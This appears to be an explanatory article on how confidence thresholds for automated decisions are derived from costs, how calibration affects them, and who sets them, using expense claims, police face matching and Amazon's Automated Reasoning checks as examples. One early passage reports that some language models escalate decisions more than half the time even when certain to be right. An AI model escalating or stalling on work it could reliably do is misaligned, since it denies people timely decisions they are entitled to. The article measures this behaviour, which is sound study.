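# Confidence thresholds for automated decisions: how they are set, who sets them, and whether language models' confidence scores can support them

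## What a confidence threshold does and how to derive one

A confidence threshold is the minimum score at which an automated system acts on its verdict without review. The system might read a cheque, match a face, moderate a comment or, increasingly, use a large language model to check a document or another model's answer. It returns a verdict and a confidence score, a number meant to express how likely the verdict is to be correct. A step called the gate compares the score with the threshold. Verdicts that score at or above the threshold take effect, and the system escalates the rest to a person or a stronger model.

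The idea is about as old as machine reading. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a machine that reads worn or badly printed characters and can reject a character instead of reading it, which is equivalent to escalating a case. He assigned a weight to each kind of outcome (a misreading, a rejection or a correct reading) and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

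Most of what follows uses one example, a company that checks expense claims with a language model. The model reads the claim and the receipt and returns a verdict, "within policy" or "outside policy", with a score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches the threshold, the program automatically pays or refuses the claim; otherwise someone in the finance department looks at it. The company and its figures are invented, but the arrangement is ordinary. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, describe a program that pays, holds or rejects invoices in much the same way.

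### Who sets the number

The finance department can set the threshold itself, which makes it a user-set threshold. The advantage is that the department knows what a wrongly paid claim costs and what its reviewers earn. But it may not know how reliable the model's scores are, such as whether a score of 0.9 means the model is right nine times in ten.

The software supplier can set the threshold instead, by shipping a default or by sorting scores into "high" and "low" confidence before the customer sees them. A supplier-set threshold has the opposite weakness, because the supplier may have tested the scores thoroughly but not know what an error costs this particular company. For example, two-class models in the widely used programming library scikit-learn choose between labels at a probability of 0.5 by default, and scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*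 describes that default as "most likely not optimal for the task at hand". This cut-off only chooses between two labels. If a company also used 0.5 as the minimum confidence for processing expense claims automatically, no claim would go to review, because the likelier of two labels always has a probability of at least 0.5.

If nobody sets a number, the model decides whether to answer or hand the case over, and the threshold is implicit. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured this threshold for eight language models on decisions about hotel bookings, loans, Wikipedia comments and film preferences. They gave the language model an accuracy figure from a simple statistical model with each case and asked whether to act on its prediction or escalate. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model escalates half the time. It was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the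 smaller GPT-5-nano. For two models the fitted line put it above 100%, meaning they would escalate more than half the time even if they were certain to be right. Neither size nor model family predicted the threshold, so a company that leaves the decision to the model is using a threshold it doesn't know.

### Deriving the threshold from costs

Let p be the probability that the verdict on a claim is correct, C the cost of acting on a wrong verdict, and r the cost of a review. Acting on the verdict costs (1 − p)C on average. Reviewing costs r, assuming for the moment that reviewers are always right. So the gate should accept when

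(1 − p)C ≤ r, that is, when p ≥ 1 − r/C.

Suppose a wrong verdict costs $200 and a review $5. The threshold is then 1 − 5/200 = 0.975.

This is Chow's rule, with the cost of rejection written as a share of the cost of an error. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, state the rule as rejecting whenever the chance of error exceeds 1 − t, where the relative costs determine t. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju write the threshold as 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of a review (40 for the expense claims). They prove that this threshold has a lower expected cost than any other if the probabilities are accurate.

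Of the two costs, r is easier to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, multiplies the reviewers' time by their hourly rate. At $50 an hour, a six-minute review costs $5. C takes more guesswork because it includes both the money paid out on bad claims and the inconvenience of refusing good ones. If C is $100, the threshold should be 0.95, which tolerates a 5% chance of error in a single claim. If C is $400, the threshold should be 0.9875, which tolerates a quarter of that chance, or 1.25%.

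Reviewers also make mistakes. If a reviewer gets 2% of claims wrong, at the same $200 each, then a review costs an average of $5 plus $4 in errors, and the threshold falls to 1 − 9/200 = 0.955. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives the general rule: review when the probability of a correct reading is below 1 − e − r/C, where e is the reviewer's error rate. Worse reviewers therefore mean more automation, because their reviews are worth less. The error rate should be the rate on the claims that reach the reviewer, which are the hard ones. If it is 10% there, the threshold drops to 0.875. Lonkar recommends that companies record how often reviewers catch a machine error, miss one, or change a correct reading, so that they can estimate this rate instead of guessing.

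C also varies from claim to claim, so a single threshold will be too strict for small amounts and too lax for large ones. If the loss is the amount claimed, a $20 lunch calls for a threshold of 0.75 and a $2,000 flight for 0.9975. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a similar example with card payments. A bank that approves a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and one that approves a legitimate payment earns 2% of it. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20. The bank should therefore approve a $20 payment if the probability that it is legitimate is at least 0.66, but a $2,000 payment only if that probability is at least about 0.97.

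Elkan also warns against measuring different costs from different baselines, which is an easy mistake to make with the expense gate. If the company charges itself $200 for every error that gets through and also credits itself $200 for every error that a reviewer catches, it counts the same money twice, and the threshold comes out at 0.9875 instead of 0.975.

#### When there is no reviewer

Many systems that answer questions have nobody to escalate to, and the alternative to answering is abstention. Give the system 1 point for a right answer, take away λ points for a wrong one, and give nothing for abstaining. Answering is then worth p − (1 − p)λ on average, which is at least zero when

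p ≥ λ/(1 + λ).

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, a penalty of 3 gives 0.75, and a penalty of 9 gives 0.9. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a threshold t and sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). A prompt can include such a penalty, and the model then has to apply the threshold itself.

The two formulas are equivalent. Compared with sending a verdict to review, accepting a correct one saves the company $5, and accepting a wrong one loses it $195 ($200 minus the $5 saved by skipping the review). The ratio of loss to saving is 39, so the threshold is again 39/40, or 0.975.

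#### When the two kinds of error differ

So far a wrong verdict has been a wrong verdict. But paying an invalid claim and refusing a valid one are different accidents, and there is no reason why they should cost the same. Call the first a false acceptance, costing C_FA, and the second a false rejection, costing C_FR. ("Acceptance" here refers to the claim. The gate can accept a verdict that refuses the claim.) Let q be the probability that the claim is valid. Paying it costs (1 − q)C_FA on average and refusing it costs qC_FR, so with no reviewer to turn to the company should pay when

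q ≥ C_FA/(C_FA + C_FR).

If a false acceptance costs $200 and a false rejection costs $50, the company should pay claims that have at least a 0.8 probability of being valid. Elkan's general formula also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions, and it still produces a single threshold.

When a reviewer is available at $5 per claim, automatic payment is worth it if (1 − q) × $200 is at most $5, which means q is at least 0.975. Automatic refusal is worth it if q × $50 is at most $5, which means q is at most 0.10. Claims in between go to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out Chow's rule for two classes with equal error costs in the same way. If abstaining costs a fraction c of an error, the rule decides one way above 1 − c, the other way below c, and abstains in between. The paper also notes that when c is 0.2, probabilities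 of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same action. A score can therefore be quite wrong without doing any harm, as long as it falls on the same side of each threshold as the true probability.

### Two rules that leave out the costs

Sometimes nobody can or wants to decide how many reviewer hours it is worth spending to avoid an error, such as a wrong diagnosis. Two other ways of choosing a threshold don't require that decision. To see how they differ from the cost rule, suppose a model gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 expense claims, and its confidence scores match its accuracy exactly.

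| Confidence score | Claims | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Average cost of accepting one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 500 | 495 | 5 | $2 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 95 | 5 | $10 |
| 0.85 | 200 | 170 | 30 | $30 |
| 0.70 | 200 | 140 | 60 | $60 |

Accepting every verdict costs $20,000 in errors, and reviewing every claim costs $5,000, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. The cost rule sets the threshold at 0.975, so only the verdicts in the top row are accepted. Five errors cost $1,000 and 500 reviews cost $2,500, for a total of $3,500, and no other threshold costs less. Coverage, the share of cases that the gate accepts, is 50%. Selective risk, the error rate among accepted cases, is 1%.

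A company might instead set a target for selective risk and use the lowest threshold that meets it. If the target is 5%, the threshold drops to 0.85 and coverage rises to 80%, because the top three rows together contain 40 errors in 800 claims, which is exactly 5%. The errors now cost $8,000 and the remaining reviews cost $1,000, for a total of $9,000. The company would have spent less by reviewing every claim.

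This is because a target constrains only the average error rate. The 500 easy claims have so few errors that the average still meets the target when 200 claims with a 15% error rate, three times the target, are included. The cost rule applies to each claim separately, including the least certain one that gets through, so easy claims can't offset uncertain ones. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that in general, under the target rule, the best cut-off on the risk of a single case is never below the target and may be well above it. Controlling the average may suit an insurer concerned with total losses, but an employee whose claim scores 0.85 might care more about the risk of error on that claim.

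The other rule that needs no cost figures sets the threshold by how many cases the reviewers can handle. If they can handle 400 of the 1,000 claims, the gate sends them the 400 with the lowest scores, which puts the threshold at 0.95 and lets 10 errors through. The abstract of Chow's 1957 paper mentions this rule as the one that gives the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. Franc and colleagues treat it formally and prove that all three rules lead to policies that order the cases by risk and accept those below a cut-off, differing only in where the cut-off is.

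Capacity is a real constraint, but the capacity rule does not show how much money the constraint costs. With room for only 200 reviews, the company is back at a threshold of 0.85 and a bill of $9,000, and each further review of a claim from the 0.85 row would save $25. The three rules also react differently when the claims change. If a batch of blurred receipts arrives, recalculating the threshold under a capacity rule keeps the workload constant but lets the error rate rise, while recalculating it under a target rule maintains the error rate but lengthens the queue. The cost rule needs no recalculation as long as the scores still match the model's accuracy. Under a target rule, a threshold that meets its target on a few hundred past claims may also miss it on new ones, but some methods attach a statistical guarantee to the threshold.

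### Whether the score deserves to be called a probability

The formulas above use p, but the gate has only a score. Calibration is how closely the score matches p. When a calibrated system scores cases at 0.8, about 80% of them are correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between mean score and accuracy across groups of cases with similar scores, weighted by group size. The ECE for the table above is zero.

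Calibration error is also zero for a much worse score. If the model attached 0.90 to every verdict, its calibration would be perfect, because it is right on 90% of them. But no threshold could separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones. The gate would accept all 1,000 claims at a threshold of 0.90 or lower and none at a higher one.

The constant score is at the right level, but it cannot distinguish correct verdicts from wrong ones. Two measures detect this flaw. The area under the ROC curve is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. Resolution depends on how far each group's accuracy is from the overall accuracy.

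Resolution comes out of a decomposition of the Brier score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct verdict counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Rafe and Das trace it to a 1950 paper by Brier, and its decomposition to one by Murphy in 1973:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Here s is the score of a group, a is the accuracy in that group and A is the overall accuracy. Reliability is the weighted average of (s − a)² and, despite its name, should be small. Resolution is the weighted average of (a − A)² and should be large. Uncertainty is A(1 − A), which depends only on how often the model is right.

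Here are three scores for the same 1,000 verdicts. The matched score is the one in the first table, and the constant score is 0.90 for every verdict. The inflated score has the same four groups of claims as the matched score, but with values of 0.995, 0.985, 0.975 and 0.90.

| | Matched score | Inflated score | Constant score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.071 | 0 |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
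| Reliability | 0 | 0.011 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Uncertainty | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.088 | 0.090 |
| Total cost with the threshold at 0.975 | $3,500 | $9,000 | $5,000 |

The constant score ties with the matched one on ECE, and the inflated score ties with it on area under the curve. The Brier score correctly ranks the matched score first, but it puts the inflated score slightly ahead of the constant one, even though the inflated score costs $4,000 more at this threshold. This is not too surprising, since none of these measures was designed for a threshold of 0.975.

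The same split shows up with real answers. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, compared several ways of scoring the answers of a small open model, mostly to questions about a given passage. When the model stated its own confidence along with the answer, the ECE was 0.07, as low as any in the comparison, but the resolution was only 0.012. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal state had an ECE of 0.22 and a resolution of 0.064. Anyone choosing by ECE would have picked the score that barely separates right from wrong. (The model has only two billion parameters, and a larger one may judge its own answers better.)

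ECE also barely reflects rare, extreme errors, because it averages over thousands of cases. Wu and colleagues propose a measure that is more sensitive to them, which averages the answer-or-abstain payoff over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A correct answer with score s gets s points, and a wrong one gets s + ln(1 − s). A wrong answer therefore gets about −1.4 points at a score of 0.9 and about −5.9 at 0.999. They find that models with similar ECE can differ widely on this measure.

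### What miscalibration costs, and what can be repaired

For a gate, calibration matters close to the threshold, as the inflated score shows. The claims it scores at 0.975 just reach the threshold, but the model is right on only 85% of them. Accepting one loses $30 on average, while a review would have cost $5. Across the 200 claims with this score, the excess cost is $5,000. The claims scored 0.985 add another $500, which accounts for the rest of the difference between $9,000 and $3,500. The scores of 0.90 are off by even more, 20 percentage points, but this adds no cost because those claims go to review anyway.

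DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that in the simplest case, where every score is too high by the same amount, the effective threshold falls by that amount. For example, if scores are 0.02 too high, a threshold of 0.975 acts like one of 0.955. They also prove that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias, whether scores are too high or too low. Overconfidence can be more expensive, because it can let through a claim that is almost certain to cost $200, while an underconfident score wastes at most the $5 for a needless review.

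The bias may also differ between verdicts. For example, the model may judge valid claims well but be overconfident when refusing doubtful ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. For the expense gate, that would mean one threshold for paying a claim and another for refusing it.

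The more usual remedy is to correct the scores. Recalibration fits a curve from raw score to observed accuracy, using labelled cases kept out of training. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve with two parameters, one for its slope and one for its position. Temperature scaling has one parameter, T. It divides the raw outputs from which a network computes its probabilities by T, and a T above 1 pulls the probabilities towards an even split. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling standard with a 2017 paper showing that modern neural networks were poorly calibrated. Rafe and Das still describe the method as a common baseline.

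Such corrections can work very well. With Platt scaling, Alves and Vermeersch reduced the ECE of their trained classifier from 0.22 to 0.006. The area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.88 because it depends only on which of two cases has the higher score, and remapping scores with a curve that always rises doesn't change their order. The inflated score can therefore be fully repaired by mapping 0.975 to 0.85 and correcting the other three values in the same way, which restores the matched score and recovers the $5,500. Remapping the constant score can't separate the 1,000 claims, because they all have the same value and would all receive the same new one.

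A correction can make the ranking worse. Histogram binning creates ties by replacing all the scores in a range with one number. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that the method lowered the area under the curve, and that better calibration in general did not improve selective classification in its tests.

There is one small exception to the rule about rankings. Temperature scaling preserves the order of cases when there are two options, but can change it when there are three or more, because the top probability then depends on how the other options share the remainder. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with three options. One case has raw outputs of −2, −3 and −3, and another has 0, −0.1 and −3. With T at 1, their top probabilities are 0.576 and 0.512. With T at 3, they are 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses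 their order. This could in principle improve a ranking, but according to the paper, it is likely to matter for very few inputs.

All of this assumes that new claims resemble the held-out ones. Elkan works out what happens when only the share of each class differs. Suppose 95% of claims were valid when the company recalibrated its scores, but only 90% are now, while valid and invalid claims each look much as they did before. Then a claim with a calculated probability of 0.975 of being valid actually has a probability of about 0.949. The gate still pays such claims, at an average cost of about $10 each, twice the price of a review.

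## Police face matching: a vendor's default and a user's choice

The formulas for the expense gate all need the probability that a verdict is correct, which face-matching software doesn't supply. It scores how alike two faces are, and somebody has to decide how high a score counts as a match. A vendor's default threshold caused a dispute in the United States in 2018, and in 2024 British police forces objected to a threshold set by their own chiefs' council.

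### From two photographs to a score

Face-matching software converts each face into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the lists for known faces, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*. The result is a similarity score, and each supplier has its own scale. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, covers Cognitec's software, with thresholds between 0.70 and 0.90. In the laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), Idemia's scores ran from 1,077 to 18,922.

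A threshold for one product therefore means nothing on another. Essex Police seem to have missed this when they said they would set their live cameras "at 0.6 or above" to keep errors even across ethnic groups. Campaigners pointed out that the figure came from a test of a different company's software, as reported in Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*.

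The scores wouldn't be probabilities even if every product used a scale from 0 to 1. The laboratory's 401 volunteers included a pair of identical twins. When the software compared one twin with the other, the score fell in the range it usually gives two photographs of the same person. That score is a fair measure of resemblance, but it would be badly wrong as a probability that the two photographs show the same person.

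Testers usually choose the threshold by looking at false matches. They search a database for people who are not in it, so that every match is false, and count how many searches return a match at each threshold. With Idemia's software, a threshold of 1,860 gave a false match in 10% of these searches, 2,010 gave 5% and 2,343 gave 1%. Testers also search for people who are in the database, to measure how many genuine matches each threshold misses.

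The false match rate is the share of people who are not in the database for whom the software returns a match anyway. A target for this rate therefore differs from a target for selective risk, which is the share of accepted verdicts that are wrong. Suppose a threshold finds 99% of the people who are in the database and returns a wrong face for 2.7% of those who aren't. If half the people the police search for are in the database, 97% of the searches that return a match are for someone who is there. If only 5% are, the figure drops to 66% with the same software and threshold.

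The size of the database matters as well. If each comparison between different people has a chance f of producing a false match, a search through N photographs has a chance of

1 − (1 − f)^N

of producing at least one, which is close to Nf as long as Nf is small. The laboratory's test of the software used in Essex followed this pattern closely. Biometric Update gives the false match rate as 1 in 57,000 searches with 1,800 photographs on the watchlist and 1 in 5,700 with 18,000. So a force that adds photographs without raising its threshold is accepting more false matches.

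### The Rekognition test

*Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* (Snow, 2018) describes a July 2018 test of Rekognition, an image-analysis service that Amazon sells over the internet. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, used Rekognition to compare public photographs of every sitting member of the House and Senate with 25,000 publicly available arrest photographs. It kept Amazon's default match settings. Rekognition matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs of other people.

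The default threshold was 80%. Suppe (2018), in *Amazon's facial recognition tool misidentified 28 members of Congress in ACLU test*, explained this as "80 percent certainty or more", which is how most people would read it, but all 28 of these false matches scored at least 80%.

Rekognition compared each of the 535 members with 25,000 photographs, making about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is roughly two per million comparisons. But because each search involved 25,000 comparisons, that low rate still produced a false match for 5% of the members. At the same rate per comparison, a search through 19 million photographs, about the number in the UK's police database, would turn up around 40 wrong faces.

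Snow reports that nearly 40% of the false matches, which must mean 11 of the 28, were of people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress. Six of the falsely matched members belonged to the Congressional Black Caucus, including the civil rights leader John Lewis. Roughly 10% of members of colour were falsely matched, compared with 4% of the others. Gizmodo mistakenly reported non-white members' share of the errors, 39%, as their error rate. Eleven is a small number, but if Rekognition had been equally likely to mismatch everyone, a share that large would occur only about 1.5% of the time.

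Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the wrong setting. A spokesperson told Route Fifty that 80% was acceptable for "hot dogs, chairs, animals", and that the company guided police customers to use at least 95% (*Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems*, 2018). Matt Wood, a general manager at Amazon Web Services, put the figure at 99% in a blog post and called the 80% default "not the right setting for public safety use cases". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reprints the passage in *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* (2018). Wood compared the threshold to an oven's temperature and, according to GeekWire, warned against throwing away the oven because a wrong setting might burn the pizza.

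Amazon also reran the test with a threshold of 99% and more than 30 times as many faces. It found no false matches for any member of Congress, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon dismisses ACLU criticism of its facial recognition technology*. At the ACLU's rate of two per million, a database that size would have produced more than 800, so the higher threshold made a large difference. But anyone can eliminate false matches by raising a threshold far enough. To judge whether 99% is a good setting, a police force would also need to know how many genuine matches it loses. Gizmodo also noticed that Wood's post did not specifically rebut the racial disparity.

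Snow stresses that the test used the same system Amazon offers to the public, with Amazon's default settings, and that a sheriff's department in Oregon was already using it. The ACLU's case did not depend on 80% being a sensible choice. It wanted Congress to impose a moratorium on police use of face recognition. A recommended threshold is a much weaker measure, since a police force is free to ignore it or may never hear of it.

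The 80% threshold was Amazon's own default, and Amazon was right that it was a poor setting for searching arrest photographs. A police customer who left it unchanged would have been using a threshold that Amazon considered suitable for recognizing objects such as hot dogs. A customer who looked for advice that week could have found a recommendation of either 95% or 99%.

### The UK police database

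British police forces can search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. An officer submits a still from a security camera, phone or doorbell, and the software returns a list of candidates. Forces run around 25,000 of these searches a month, according to *Summary* (2025) by the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, which supplies the system. In *Police*, a minister's answer to a parliamentary question, Jones (2025) calls the ministry the "provider" and the forces the "users". The forces controlled the threshold through the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates them.

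The National Physical Laboratory tested the Cognitec software behind these searches on about 180,000 custody photographs, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and White people and of men and women. It ran 3,513 searches for volunteers whose photographs were in the set and 3,914 for volunteers whose photographs were not. The last five columns of the table below show how often searches for volunteers not in the set returned a wrong face.

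| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face: everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, 2.7% of searches for people who weren't in the set returned a wrong face, but the rate varied widely between groups. It was 0.1% for White women, 0.4% for Black men, and about 100 times as high for Black women as for White women. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed some groups more often than others, finding 98% of Asian volunteers, 91% of White volunteers and 87% of Black volunteers.

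False matches and missed matches harm different people. The laboratory points out that a false match affects somebody in the database, who may become a suspect, and not the unknown person in the security footage. The two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity, so who is wrongly matched depends partly on whom the police search for. When the laboratory reweighted its results at 0.70 to match arrest figures, White men became the largest group among the wrong top candidates, at 29%, though they made up 69% of the arrests. Black people made up 25% of the wrong candidates and about 10% of the arrests.

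Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. According to NPCC documents reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey, December 2025), the NPCC then raised the threshold to a level that greatly reduced the bias, and the share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now gave "results of limited benefit", and the following month the NPCC reversed its decision. A later inspection dates both the increase and the reversal to November 2024. The data protection regulator, the ICO, heard about the bias only a year later. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) said it was "disappointing" that nobody had told it before.

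Neither the Home Office nor the NPCC would tell Wilding and Boffey what the threshold now was. The Home Office summary suggests it was about 0.80 or lower. It says the police's operational setting finds over 99% of genuine matches, and in the laboratory's results that rate appears only at thresholds of about 0.80 and below, where the differences between groups are large.

In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removed more than nine-tenths of the false matches and lost under 2% of the genuine ones, which makes the reversal look hard to defend. But the volunteers' photographs were in focus and generally of good quality, and the laboratory warns that image quality affects the scores and may require a different threshold. A stricter setting probably loses more genuine matches on grainy footage. The real database is also about 100 times the size of the test set. If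 false matches grew in proportion, the 0.2% at 0.85 would become nearly 20%, and the rate at 0.80 would be over 90%. The test therefore doesn't show how many of the lost leads were useful. Neither does the drop from 56% to 14% that the forces complained about, because it includes both lost false matches and lost genuine ones.

### The police case for a low threshold

In the expense example, a verdict above the threshold takes effect without review. Here, only candidates above the threshold are shown to a person. A trained operator compares the faces, an investigating officer checks again, and the officer is supposed to find other evidence before acting. The Home Office's summary stresses that the software makes no decisions and that its matches are not evidence. If reviewers catch the false matches, a low threshold does little more than add to their work, while a high one can permanently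 exclude a suspect.

The potential loss is substantial. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identification typically took minutes with these searches and around fourteen days without them. In one case, the force arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, and he later received a life sentence.

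How low a force should set the threshold depends on how accurate its reviewers are and whose losses it counts. Suppose a correct lead is worth £1,000 to the force and checking a candidate costs £20. A candidate is then worth checking if the chance of a genuine match is at least 2%. But if reviewers accept 5% of the wrong faces, and each such mistake does £20,000 of harm to an innocent person, counting that harm raises the minimum to 51%. If reviewers accept only 0.1% of the wrong faces, the minimum is about 4%. These figures are invented, and a force would still have to find the similarity score that corresponds to the minimum, because the score isn't a probability. The force gets the lead and pays the reviewer, but the harm falls on someone who has no say in the threshold, so a force that looks only at its own results will set it too low.

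The police position therefore depends heavily on the quality of the review, which the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, found uneven in 2026. Investigators did not always corroborate a match before acting on it, and about a third of officers were wrong or unsure about whether a match counts as evidence of identification, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found a few cases in which overreliance on the software "led to inappropriate investigative action". Of the 43 forces in England and Wales, seven had not appointed an auditor, and 22 submitted an incomplete audit return or none.

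The New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026) reports that police wrongly arrested Alvi Choudhury, 26, at his home in Southampton after Thames Valley Police's software matched him to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes, which he said he had never visited. Officers held him for nine hours, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch. His arrest doesn't show that the lower threshold or the bias was to blame. The inspectors couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. As of November 2025 forces had reported none from searches of the national database, but auditing is so patchy that the lack of reports is weak evidence. The inspectors also found that forces generally could not show that the searches had improved their performance.

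New software may make the choice of threshold easier. In the laboratory's test of Idemia's algorithm, the highest score for two different people (excluding twins) was 3,051 and the lowest for the same person was 3,981, so any threshold between them produced no errors for any group. But that test used the same volunteers and the same set of about 180,000 custody photographs, and a search through 19 million faces is far more likely to find a lookalike who scores above 3,051. The Home Office plans to make the algorithm available to forces in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. It also plans a law that would require independent evidence that such software does not discriminate, and a regulator with the power to pause its use.

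## Checking claims in commercial products: who sets the threshold

Amazon's default threshold for Rekognition was a poor setting for arrest photographs, but a police force could see the number and change it. Companies that sell automated checks on text and documents differ in how much of the threshold setting they leave to customers. Amazon lets customers set the threshold for a check on chatbot answers. Box suggests starting thresholds for data that its software extracts from documents. GPTZero, which detects AI-written text, sorts its verdicts into confidence categories that it tuned itself.

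### How Amazon's check works

Automated Reasoning checks are part of Bedrock, Amazon's service for building applications on language models. They are meant for chatbots that answer questions about rules, such as who qualifies for a mortgage or a refund. The customer uploads a document containing the rules, and a language model turns it into formal logic. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* gives the example of a policy that makes employees eligible for parental leave if they are full-time and have worked for more than 12 months. The formal version has three variables, isFullTime, tenureMonths and eligibleForParentalLeave, each with a description in plain English.

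When the chatbot answers a question, several language models separately translate the exchange into those variables. Suppose a full-time employee with 18 months' tenure asks whether they are eligible for parental leave, and the chatbot says yes. The translation has two premises (isFullTime is true and tenureMonths is 18) and one claim (eligibleForParentalLeave is true). The confidence score is the share of models whose translations agree in meaning.

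Translations that reach the threshold go to a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The result is VALID if the claim must be true given the rules and the premises, INVALID if it can't be true, SATISFIABLE if it could be true or false, and IMPOSSIBLE if the premises contradict each other or the rules. AWS acknowledges that the translations may contain errors but describes the solver's step as mathematically sound, meaning that a correct translation gets the result the rules imply.

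According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the check returns findings without blocking anything. The customer has to write the code that uses these findings to show the answer, rewrite it or ask a question. The threshold therefore controls which translations get a verdict, but not what happens afterward.

### A dial with three positions

The setting, confidenceThreshold, is optional and takes any value from 0 to 1. It is the minimum agreement required among the translations, but AWS's reference page, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig*, links it to "policy violations", which makes it sound like confidence that an answer breaks the rules. The reference page gives no default, and the concepts page recommends starting with the default without giving its value. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, AWS's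 paper on the service by An, Bayless and colleagues, puts it at 3/3, or complete agreement.

Their system uses three models, so a translation can score only 1/3, 2/3 or 1. Any threshold above 2/3 requires all three models to agree, so 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 behave identically. The sample command in AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* sets the threshold to 0.8, which with three models is the same as the default. A customer who rounds two-thirds up to 0.67 may accidentally require all three to agree, unless AWS rounds its scores too. In general, a threshold has only k distinct settings with k models. Thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95 would behave identically with fewer than ten models.

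Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 2 years. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot says yes. The description of tenureMonths is "How long the employee has worked", which AWS gives as an example of one that is too vague. Two models convert two years to 24 months, and the third sets tenureMonths to 2.

| Threshold | 24 months (two models) | 2 months (one model) | Overall result |
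|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3, such as 0.9 | No verdict | No verdict | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| Above 1/3 and up to 2/3, such as 0.5 | VALID | No verdict | TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS |
| 1/3 or lower, such as 0.3 | VALID | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |

At a threshold of 0.9, neither translation has enough support. The service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS with both readings and a scenario that shows how they differ, so the company's program can ask the employee to clarify or send the question to the personnel department. At 0.5, the 24-month reading is VALID, but the 2-month reading still has too little support, so the service adds an ambiguity finding. AWS uses the worst finding as the overall result and ranks ambiguity worst, so the result is the same as at 0.9. At 0.3, the solver checks both readings. The 2-month reading is SATISFIABLE because the rule covers who is eligible but not what happens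 to everyone else. SATISFIABLE ranks below VALID, so it is the overall result.

If the service follows these rules exactly, this correct answer cannot receive an overall VALID at any threshold. Lowering the threshold gets the answer approved only if the company's program acts on the individual VALID finding and ignores the warning next to it.

A better description of the variable, one that tells the models to convert years to months, should lead all three to 24, making the answer VALID at every threshold. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* accordingly calls changing the threshold "a last resort". An and colleagues also had a language model rewrite rejected answers using the check's feedback. Within five rounds, 69% of the SATISFIABLE answers became VALID, but only 25% of the ambiguous ones did. They found that revising the policy worked better for ambiguous cases.

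### What the threshold can't catch

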